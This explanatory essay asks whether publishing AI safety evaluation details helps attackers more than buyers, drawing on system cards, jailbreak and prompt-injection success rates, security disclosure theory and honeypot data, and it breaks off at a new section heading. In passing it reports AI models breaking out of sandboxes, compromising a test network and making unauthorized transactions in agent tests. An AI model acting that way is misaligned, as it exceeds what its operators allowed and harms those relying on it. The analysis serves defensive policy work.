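# Does publishing AI safety evaluation details help attackers more than buyers?

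## What a safety evaluation publishes and who reads it

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do, or help someone do, and how well the protections around it hold. Developers run these evaluations themselves, usually before a release, and also bring in private testing firms and government institutes. Some of the findings become public. Companies and public bodies read them when choosing a model, and anyone who wants to misuse a model can read them too.

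### The documents

The main document is the system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a model, its tests, its limits and its safeguards. The form comes from a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues for a standard description of machine-learning models and their intended uses. Developers publish cards when they release models and often revise them afterwards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, and its *Deployment safety* page lists shorter addenda for updated models. Some cards are as long as books. The technology news site VentureBeat counted 153 pages for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and well under half that for OpenAI's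 GPT-5.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. Much of this work reaches the public only as a few paragraphs in the developer's card, but some testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), publish their own reports. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, two weeks after the GPT-6.2 card, describes attacks on a simulated company network that the institute had built without deliberately including a way in. Both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its figures show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

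On the same day, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, opened a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. The company also tests models privately for the large developers, but it pays for the tracker's tests itself, keeps editorial control and lets others reuse the results. It argues that much of the developers' own test data stays private. The claim is plausible, but Gray Swan has a commercial interest in making it because it sells testing.

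A third-party audit is an examination of a model or its developer by a body outside the company. For Claude Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) records, the outside testers were AISI, a body called Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. An auditor's findings may reach the reader only in the developer's summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives METR's work on automated AI research one sentence in the executive summary, to the effect that it agreed with Anthropic's own assessment. Where the auditor publishes separately, a reader can compare. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, did so with a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and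 possibly 3. He thought it hard to square with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. (The estimate concerned a different internal model, which he acknowledges, so the comparison is loose.)

Outside testers often work with material that readers of the card will not see. OpenAI says its collaboration with AISI involved unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed.

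### Terms from computer security

These documents take much of their vocabulary from software security, where some terms are defined too narrowly for AI models. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) found this definition too narrow for machine learning. They proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, whether or not anyone has breached the system's security. In their example, a developer claims that a model treats demographic groups alike and an independent auditor clears it, but someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never checked.

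A safeguard is anything that limits misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. Safeguards can be changed separately from the underlying model. For example, Anthropic releases one model as Fable for general use and as Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model instead.

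A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for another person's AI agent to read and follow. Testers usually report both as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to figures VentureBeat collected, Gray Swan's automated attacker got past Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

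Software makers fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code that removes that weakness. Model developers more often speak of mitigations, because retraining or filtering may reduce a behaviour without removing it.

Two customs govern when outsiders may learn of a weakness. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, after allowing time for a fix. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Both customs developed for software bugs and concern a single known weakness. A system card differs because the vendor writes it and it covers hundreds of tests.

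### Three levels of detail

The contents of a card, a red-team report or an audit fall into three levels of detail. Results are the model's scores. Methods cover who the testers were, what access they had, how many tries they made and what they counted as a success. Working attacks are the inputs that broke the model, in a form someone else could reuse.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports many results, including comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused more harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of them compared with 99% for Sol.

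OpenAI also discloses a fair amount about its methods. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks through a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had stopped a request, which ordinary users cannot see. OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity in two steps, first by how much more forbidden help it unlocked and then by how much of the model's ability remained. The firms found nothing that met the criteria. OpenAI's own red-teamers had more information, since they could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the attacked model's computing time.

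OpenAI reports that this search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write software exploits. The company says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them against adapted attacks. Its account of the jailbreak testing includes methods and results but leaves out the jailbreaks themselves.

Some material doesn't fit neatly into one level. For example, the card describes OpenAI's misuse monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on biology or cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the answer. This description fits best with methods because it shows what safeguards the testers faced, although it is neither a score nor a test procedure.

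Spam filters, an older technology, show why the level matters. Cattell and colleagues consider someone who reports that a filter let a message through. The report is of little use because everybody expects a filter to make mistakes, and even thousands of missed messages may change nothing beyond the training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter is far more useful to the vendor, and would also be far more useful to a spammer.

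### The readers

People come to these documents with different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Company buyers | Which model to buy, for which tasks, and with what protection of their own around it |
| Government buyers | The same, and whether the model may handle sensitive data or public services |
| Downstream developers, who build products on another firm's model | Which settings and interfaces to use, and which safeguards to add |
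| Regulators | Whether to accept the developer's account of the risks, ask for more, or step in |
| Researchers | Which findings to check and which weaknesses to study |
| Rival developers | Which defences to copy, and which weaknesses to look for in their own models |
| Low-skill attackers, who can paste in an attack that someone else wrote | Whether to try, and on which model |
| Middle-skill attackers, who can adapt a technique from a description | Which technique to take up, and what to change in it |
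| High-skill attackers, who can find new attacks with time, money and automated tools | Where to spend the effort |

Buyers usually want to know about specific risks rather than whether a model is safe overall. A company whose agent reads email from strangers, for example, cares about prompt injection and how many attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat advises security teams to ask vendors for attack success rates at 50 and 200 attempts, and to find out who challenges the red team's conclusions before release. Even so, published figures may not allow a fair comparison between vendors.

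Downstream developers need finer detail. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without an instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the instruction and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI chose difficult tests, so these are not everyday error rates, but a firm still running Sol has a strong reason to keep the instruction. OpenAI also discloses in the card that it does not monitor Astra on one interface, Chat Completions, for actions outside the user's instructions, and a firm can act on that information right away.

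Rival developers are hard to classify because they can use a competitor's findings either to make their own models safer or to copy the product. Anthropic and OpenAI both report defences against illicit distillation, in which someone collects answers from their models and trains another model on those answers.

Breaking a model's safeguards and using its output take different skills, and an attacker may have either without the other. The skill levels in the table refer to breaking safeguards, where a published attack would save someone the most work. Anthropic's biological thresholds concern skill at using the output. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher, CB-2, covers a model that could stand in for rare experts in developing a new one. OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks that work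 across many requests will probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

### The question

Take one detail, such as a score, a description of a test or a jailbreak. Let B stand for the losses that buyers avoid because they choose and protect their models well, and A for the harm that attackers do. Publishing the detail changes both:

ΔB = B if the detail is public − B if it stays private

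ΔA = A if the detail is public − A if it stays private

Publication helps attackers more than buyers when ΔA is larger than ΔB. Either term can be zero, and ΔA can be negative if publication pushes the developer to close a weakness before many people have used it. Other readers affect the comparison by changing A or B. For example, a researcher who uses a published method to build a better filter lowers A, and a regulator who forces a correction to a misleading score raises B. Nobody can measure A and B precisely in a common unit, but comparing outcomes with and without publication avoids the common mistake of counting everything a reader does with a detail as an effect of publishing it.

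Counterfactual possession is what each side would have had without the publication. An attacker might have found the same jailbreak alone or bought it, and a buyer might have run the test in-house or obtained the result under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer without a red team would have struggled to produce the comparison between Astra's 8.5% and Sol's 27.0%. An attacker learns from it that Sol is the easier target, which he could have discovered by trying both, but he learns no technique. If one of the unpublished jailbreaks were released, a buyer could check whether its own deployment resists that exact input. A low-skill attacker would get a jailbreak he could not have made himself, though it would work only if OpenAI's mitigations failed against it.

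Calls for "more transparency" or "less transparency" don't distinguish between these levels. A developer can be open at one level and closed at another, as OpenAI is in its account of Astra's jailbreak tests. A report's length doesn't show what kind of detail it contains, since a hundred extra pages might hold benchmark scores or reusable attacks. Developers can also publish bad news without dangerous detail. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI disclosed that its new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects, and that it had adjusted what they refuse in response. That admission reports a result and contains no jailbreak. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting it plainly.

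A developer can vary the audience as well as the content, and may show a government tester what it keeps from the public. Someone who asks OpenAI for more transparency might want success rates at higher numbers of attempts, a fuller account of what the four red-teaming firms tried, or the jailbreaks themselves, and each request has its own ΔA and ΔB.

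## Theory: what disclosure gives attackers, defenders and buyers

How much disclosure helps attackers (ΔA) compared with buyers (ΔB) depends on what each already knew, what each can do with the new detail, and whether anyone can repair the weakness. Security writers developed the theory for attackers and defenders, first for ciphers and then for software. Economists developed the theory for buyers by studying markets where sellers know more about the goods than buyers do.

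### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for openness

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good military cipher. The most famous, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause its users no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key has to stay secret. Users can change a key they suspect was stolen more easily than they can change the system, which would require new machines and manuals for everybody. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made it an assumption for designers that the enemy knows the system.

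Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from how computer security adopted this idea. They point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so keeping quiet leaves it for someone else to find. Outsiders find faults that insiders miss. The American standards body NIST relies on this when it chooses new encryption methods, and requires a full public description of every candidate. Published attacks also teach other designers what to avoid. One argument concerns buyers more than defenders: a clear statement of the threats a system does not protect against helps users decide where not to use it.

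Hall and colleagues concede that a developer who installs the best available protections and then keeps the design private may well be harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how the system operates. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security, and they argue that closed systems tend to become weaker over time for lack of outside scrutiny. They say most security researchers favour telling different people at different times, with some public disclosure at the end, and they don't ask for every detail to be published. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix what they find.

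Their history of anonymized data is useful here because it concerns a weakness that nobody managed to repair. Companies and public bodies used to remove names from datasets and then publish them, in the belief that this protected the people described. Some researchers had doubts early on, but practice changed only after others re-identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. No technique has since delivered perfect anonymity. The demonstrations helped anyway, since organizations became more reluctant to publish such data. So a working attack can help defenders even without a fix, provided they can stop doing the dangerous thing. (It did nothing for the people whose data was already public.)

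Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to a language model, whose safeguards have no obvious key. A jailbreak is somewhat like a key that the designer never issued and may not be able to change. By this analogy, the principle supports publishing how a developer's filters and monitors fit together, but not the inputs that get past them. The analogy is loose, but it captures the difference between methods and working attacks better than a general preference for openness does.

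### Swire's model: attackers who can try again

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, wanted to know why computer experts distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
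|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: outsiders find and fix faults in public code | Public domain: everybody has the information already |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: defenders need it, but so do attackers | Military: the position of a minefield |

The same jailbreak can move between categories. It belongs under information sharing if a developer can block it and other firms need to know about it to block it too, but it is closer to the minefield case if nobody can block it.

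Computer systems differ from minefields mainly because attackers can try again. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but badly against a second who saw his friend fall in, and worse still if the friend has told everyone where it is. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share what they learn.

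Swire imagines a program that can be tampered with in twelve ways, eleven of which the designer has set with traps that freeze the program permanently. An intruder who has one copy and picks a path at random has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it. Someone with a dozen copies can try each path, lose at most eleven copies, and then post the safe path online. Swire compares this to video-game players trading cheats within days of a game's release.

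A hosted chatbot is much like the program with twelve paths. Anyone with an account can try many prompts, and VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. Swire's reasoning implies that secrecy about a chatbot's safeguards will lose its value fairly quickly, though the developer can slow this somewhat. Ordinary users of OpenAI's models can't see which stage of the safeguards blocked a request, so they learn less from each failure. Closing suspicious accounts makes further attempts harder. Neither measure works for an open-weight model, because an attacker can test his own copy in private for as long as he likes.

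Monitoring resembles the hidden camera in Swire's account, which differs from a pit because an intruder can walk past it many times and learn nothing. Details of what triggers an account review may therefore stay useful to attackers for longer than details of a filter that visibly blocks them.

The model's weak point is measurement. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but objected that the amount attackers learn from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who underestimates this amount will assume attackers need weeks when they need much less time. Swire's variables also have only two values, "high" and "low". AI developers can measure a little better by running an automated attacker against their safeguards twice, once with the design documents and once without, and comparing the results.

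Swire concludes that disclosure does the most good when many third parties need to act, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. These conditions describe packaged software on millions of computers. They fit a hosted model less well because its developer can change a filter for all customers without telling any of them. Businesses that build on the model are closer to Swire's case because they have their own protections to adjust.

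### Shevlane and Dafoe: the factors on each side

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* during a dispute over OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2. The paper is about AI research rather than evaluations. They thought AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from software security without checking whether the conditions for those conclusions held, and they set out the conditions one by one.

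For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession. The more likely attackers are to get the knowledge anyway, the less publication gives them. Researchers often add that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out and have each researcher ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for setting a policy, since otherwise every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But ΔA measures only the effect of a single publication, so a rival's imminent paper does reduce it.

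The next condition is that attackers can use the knowledge. They have to notice a publication and understand it, and it has to contain enough for them to act on. Some knowledge meant for defence also helps attackers. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to learn how to detect such articles. They found that articles that had passed Grover's own detector were harder to catch afterwards. Similarly, an attacker could use a published safety filter to test inputs before sending any of them to the real service.

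Together these conditions imply that publication helps a middle group most: people skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". For an attacker of skill *s*, let *u(s)* be the chance that he can use the detail and *d(s)* the chance that he would have had it anyway. If the two are independent, the increase in his chance of having a usable attack is

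g(s) = u(s) × (1 − d(s))

Usually *u* and *d* both rise with skill, so *g* is small at both ends of the skill range. The invented figures below show how the type of detail changes the result.

| Attacker | Would have had it anyway | Can use a method | Gain from the method | Can use a working attack | Gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 0% | 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Middle skill | 20% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 72% |
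| High skill | 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 100% | 10% |

A published method mostly helps the middle group. Publishing a working attack extends the zone downwards to people who can only copy and paste, and there are probably more of them. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe the opposite extreme, a discovery that only a handful of scientists could make. Publishing it would extend the zone upwards, because even very capable attackers would otherwise lack it.

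As with attackers, the effect on defenders depends on whether they already have the information and can use it. Publication may also recruit more people to look for a solution, but it helps only if a solution exists and is practical to adopt. Software meets both conditions well, because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the weakness completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Disclosure helps defenders less with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Disclosure helps even less in nuclear engineering, because the plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker.

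Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI misuse, as with the locks, would often exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize each other by voice. Nobody can patch that, and few people would want to stop relying on voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

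That conclusion does not transfer directly to evaluation details. A jailbreak is a weakness in a particular product, and if a fix exists for a hosted model, one company can apply it everywhere. But a fix may not exist, since model behaviour is often hard to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that the defender may be a large technology company able to make the discovery itself, in which case it would learn little from publication. This is often true of AI developers, but much less often of their customers. The framework deliberately leaves out benefits other than security, so it does not account for a buyer who reads a card and picks a different supplier because of cost or quality.

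### How long to give the vendor

When a fix is possible, the timing of disclosure affects how soon it arrives. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this as a game between a vendor, who decides when to release a patch, and a public body, which decides how long to keep the vulnerability secret (the "protected period"). The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so if left alone it usually releases the patch later than would be best for society.

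A simplified version with invented numbers shows why neither extreme is best. Suppose a few attackers have found the vulnerability, so users lose $1 million a week while it is secret. Once it is public, they lose $16 million a week until it is patched. A patch ready after *t* weeks costs the vendor $64 million divided by *t*, so a faster patch costs more. The vendor bears a quarter of its users' losses, and everyone installs the patch the day it is released.

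Under permanent secrecy, finishing a week earlier saves the vendor $0.25 million. The vendor speeds up until cutting another week would cost more than that, at 16 weeks, where 64/t² = 0.25. Under instant disclosure, finishing a week earlier saves it $4 million, so it finishes in 4 weeks, but users are exposed to the higher losses throughout. It would be best for society if the vendor weighed the full $1 million a week, which gives 64/t² = 1 and a patch after 8 weeks.

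| Policy | Patch ready | Patch cost ($m) | Users' losses ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | Week 16 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Disclosure in week 8 | Week 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Instant disclosure | Week 4 | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The vendor meets the eight-week deadline because each week of delay beyond it would cost $4 million and save less than $1 million. Instant disclosure cannot be best in this version, because if the public body waited four weeks to disclose, the vendor would produce the same patch on the same day and users would lose $4 million instead of $64 million. Secrecy also fails, because it removes the pressure on the vendor to hurry.

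Arora and colleagues reach the same general conclusion in a richer model, that the public body should shorten the protected period to get the vendor to patch sooner. They also find that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. In an extension where some users can protect themselves without a patch, they find that a shorter period is justified, although users who can't may end up worse off.

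The threat of disclosure works only if the vendor can fix the weakness. If nobody knows how to fix it, users just move from the lower rate of loss to the higher one when the deadline expires. The only remaining argument for publication is then that users may protect themselves or stop using the product. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a different game between vendors, users and a hacker. In that game, disclosing vulnerabilities can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown ones with little effort. This fits with counterfactual possession, since such a hacker has less need of other people's discoveries.

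### What buyers conclude from disclosure and silence

Even when nobody is attacking them, buyers have a problem if they can't tell well-protected AI models from poorly protected ones. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, where the lemons are bad used cars. Suppose a well-protected model is worth $100,000 a year to a business and costs $80,000 to supply, while a poorly protected one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If half the models are of each kind, buyers will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Suppliers of well-protected models can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realize that only poorly protected models remain, they will pay at most $40,000. Well-protected models are no longer sold, even though some buyers would have paid $90,000 for one, which is more than it costs to supply.

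In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might solve this problem without any law. Suppose sellers can prove how good their product is, and may stay silent but can't lie. Suppose also that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every seller is silent, buyers expect 50, so every seller above 50 has a reason to disclose. Buyers then expect only 25 from those who remain silent, so every seller above 25 discloses too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers therefore take silence as a sign of bad quality.

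The argument depends on disclosure having little downside for the seller. If the downside is equivalent to losing 10 points of quality, a seller at the threshold *t* gains equally from disclosure and silence when t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20 and the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent. For an AI developer, the downside may include helping attackers, which makes silence harder to interpret. A company with excellent safeguards may withhold its jailbreaks to protect customers, but a company with terrible safeguards can give the same reason. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the wish to stay ahead of rivals, but a buyer cannot tell from the missing details which motive applies.

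Withholding results is less ambiguous. A score gives attackers little help, so a developer has less reason to withhold it, and a buyer can reasonably suspect that a missing score is poor. Likewise, if a developer publishes the success rate for one attempt but not for a hundred, a buyer should assume that the missing figure is unflattering unless the developer has a good explanation.

Claims must also be verifiable. If a weak developer can announce the same score as a strong one, buyers can't use the score to tell them apart, which is the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. Outside auditors, public test procedures and fraud law all make false claims riskier. Publishing methods matters because readers need to know the number of attempts and the definition of success to interpret a score.

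Inattentive buyers also make silence more profitable. Suppose a quarter of buyers believe whatever a seller proves but don't notice when a seller proves nothing, so they still expect 50 and overpay silent sellers. The threshold becomes t = 0.75 × t/2 + 0.25 × 50, which is again 20. If half the buyers are inattentive, it rises to 33. Hall and colleagues think that users of both security products and AI seem to create little demand for transparency, which would suggest a high threshold, though large business customers may be more careful than the public. Swire expected secrecy to be worst where competition is weak, among monopolists and government agencies.

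Safety also has several dimensions, and buyers weigh them differently. A hospital laboratory might mind GPT-6 Astra's extra refusals of harmless biology requests, while a bank would hardly notice them. No single product is therefore worst for every buyer, so buyers can't infer from a developer's silence that it is selling the worst one.

### Tests that publication spoils

Publication can also lower B without giving attackers anything, by spoiling the test. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing how a system works doesn't normally make it work less well.

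Suppose a model wrongly answers 20% of the 500 harmful requests in a safety test. If the test's author posts the requests online, a developer can train the model to refuse them. The same can happen by accident when web pages containing the test end up in the next model's training data, which researchers call contamination. If the model learns to refuse 400 leaked requests but still answers 20% of the other 100, its measured failure rate falls from 20% to 4%, even though new harmful requests succeed as often as before. Publication has then made the test less useful to buyers without teaching attackers anything, since they could have written the requests themselves.

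A score alone reveals none of the test. A description of the method lets developers tune their models to it, and the complete set of questions lets models memorize the answers. The usual precaution is to publish sample questions and keep the rest private. A tester can then compare a model's performance on the two sets, and a large gap suggests that the model was trained on the published questions. But private questions make the result harder for outsiders to verify, and voluntary disclosure depends in part on their being able to do so. An independent auditor with access to the private set can partly make up for this.

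Published jailbreaks also become less useful as tests, because once a developer has blocked the exact wording, a later test with the same input measures very little. Blocking that wording does provide some protection, though, which memorizing a list of test questions does not.

### A worked example

The two sides can go into one sum:

Net value = (buyers × chance that the detail changes a choice × loss avoided) + harm removed by fixes that publication prompts − (attackers who lacked the detail × chance that they can use it × harm each does)

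The first term is ΔB. The other two sum to −ΔA, so a positive total means publication helps buyers more than attackers. All the numbers that follow are invented.

In this hypothetical case, an AI agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. A thousand businesses are choosing a supplier, and each one that makes a better choice avoids a $50,000 loss. Five hundred people want to exploit the vulnerability against other victims. Each successful attacker does $100,000 of harm if the vulnerability can't be fixed, or $10,000 if it is soon fixed. Each type of detail is counted only for what it adds to the details listed before it, which are already public.

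- A score changes the choice of 5% of buyers. All 500 attackers lacked it, and 1% can use it, by picking this agent as their target.
- A description of the method changes the choice of another 2%. Of the attackers, 300 lacked it and 10% of those can use it.
- A working attack changes the choice of another 0.5%. It was new to 400 attackers, half of whom can use it.

If the weakness can be fixed, publishing the score prompts repairs that reduce harm by $0.5 million. The repairs reduce harm by $2 million if the method is published and by $4 million if the working attack is.

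| Detail | Weakness | Buyers' gain ($m) | Harm removed by fixes ($m) | Harm by attackers ($m) | Net value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Fixable | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | +2.95 |
| Method | Fixable | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 | +2.70 |
| Working attack | Fixable | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 | +2.25 |
| Score | Unfixable | 2.50 | 0 | 0.50 | +2.00 |
| Method | Unfixable | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| Working attack | Unfixable | 0.25 | 0 | 20.00 | −19.75 |

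On these numbers, everything is worth publishing if the weakness can be fixed. For the working attack, though, that depends on publication prompting the fix. If the developer would have acted just as quickly on a private report, the $4 million benefit no longer counts, and the net value of publishing the attack falls to −$1.75 million. The method would still be worth publishing, with a net value of +$0.70 million.

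When a weakness can't be fixed, publishing the score would do net harm only if the share of attackers able to use the score rose from 1% to more than 5%. Publishing the method does net harm under the current assumptions, but it would break even if only 100 attackers had lacked it instead of 300, or if it changed the choice of 6% of buyers instead of 2%. Publishing the working attack would break even only if all but five of the attackers already had it, or if it changed the decisions of 40% of buyers. The demonstrated attacks on anonymized data suggest that this many buyers could change their decisions, but only if they can do without the product.

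If the published method also lets developers game the test by tuning their models to it, next year's buyers can't rely on the score and lose the $2.5 million it is worth to them. Subtracting this loss reduces the method's net value to +$0.20 million when the weakness is fixable and to −$4.50 million when it isn't.

The result also depends on how much harm each attack could do. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that more dangerous misuse magnifies both the security benefits and the security harms of disclosure. If each attack did a thousand times more harm, as might be true of help with a biological weapon, the buyers' few million dollars would hardly affect the total. Publishing the working attack would then remove $4 billion of harm and add $2 billion if the weakness was fixable. If it wasn't, publication would add $20 billion of harm and remove none.

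## Field data from software: attacks and patches after disclosure

Since the early 2000s, researchers have counted attacks on software before and after disclosure. Their data can replace some of the invented numbers in the worked example, such as how many attackers already knew of a weakness, how many more attacked once it was public, and whether publication brought a fix sooner. None of the researchers studied whether customers switched to a safer product, so their data measure A much better than B.

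### Attacks on 14 decoy machines

A honeypot is a decoy computer on the internet with no real users, so almost any traffic that reaches it is suspicious. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used recordings from 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database of about 6,000, then searched the recordings for known attack patterns to count the attempts on each one. The recordings cover nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

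In each period, a vulnerability counted as secret (neither public nor patched), published (public, but without a patch) or patched (public, with a patch available). Some changed status during the year, so the same vulnerability could be compared before and after the change.

Their attacker is someone weighing up a profit. Suppose a share *n* of computers has the vulnerability and a share θ of their owners has installed the patch. An attack on a random computer then succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Each success is worth ρ, each attempt costs *c*, the attacker can make at most κ attempts, and working exploit code costs him C₀ once. He attacks if

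κ × (ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀

The total number of attacks also depends on *m*, the share of the N potential attackers who know about the vulnerability:

attacks = N × m × κ × (share of attackers whose C₀ is low enough)

Publication raises *m* and lowers C₀ as exploit code circulates, but it lowers *n* if users take precautions. A patch raises θ only as fast as users install it. Attackers can also study the patch to see what the vendor changed, which lowers C₀. The model therefore doesn't predict whether either event will increase attacks overall.

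An example with invented numbers shows how a patch could increase attacks. One computer in five is vulnerable, a successful attack is worth $10, each attempt costs 50 cents, and the attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Before anyone has the patch, he would earn $1,500 minus the cost of the exploit code. If the code costs $2,000, he doesn't attack. If the patch reveals enough to cut that cost to $400, he starts attacking, and this remains profitable until 55% of the vulnerable computers have the patch.

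The results depend on the method of analysis. The figures below are changes in attacks per machine per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret vulnerability | Patching a public one | Patching a secret one, which also makes it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression comparing each vulnerability with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Regression that also tracks time since publication and patch | Sharp rise, then decline | Sharp fall, then slow rise | Spike, then decline |

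In all three methods, publication is associated with more attacks, and so is patching a previously unknown vulnerability. The results for patching a public one conflict. Arora and colleagues put most weight on the last method because the number of attacks changes so much with time. The direction of its estimates is more believable than their size, because it predicts about 35 attacks a day on each machine a year after publication, while the honeypots recorded an average of less than one a day for each vulnerability. The simple averages are also uncertain. Three early comparisons out of eight supply nearly all of the +0.74, and each has a standard error about as large as the estimate or slightly smaller. The +0.25 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

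On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after publication when there was one. Arora and colleagues conclude that attackers learn from patches. That is plausible, although vendors may also have been quickest to patch the vulnerabilities that attackers wanted most. Public exploit code had no measurable effect on the number of attacks in this study.

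Honeypots recorded attacks in 153 of the 2,952 combinations of vulnerability and period, and in 37 of those 153, the vulnerability was still secret. These early attacks came about eight months before publication on average, so some attackers evidently didn't need the announcement. The true number of these early attacks may be lower if the attack patterns also matched attempts on older, similar weaknesses.

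Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks, which is a small sample for conclusions about timing. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular company, and they record attempts rather than losses.

### Earlier attacks, the same total

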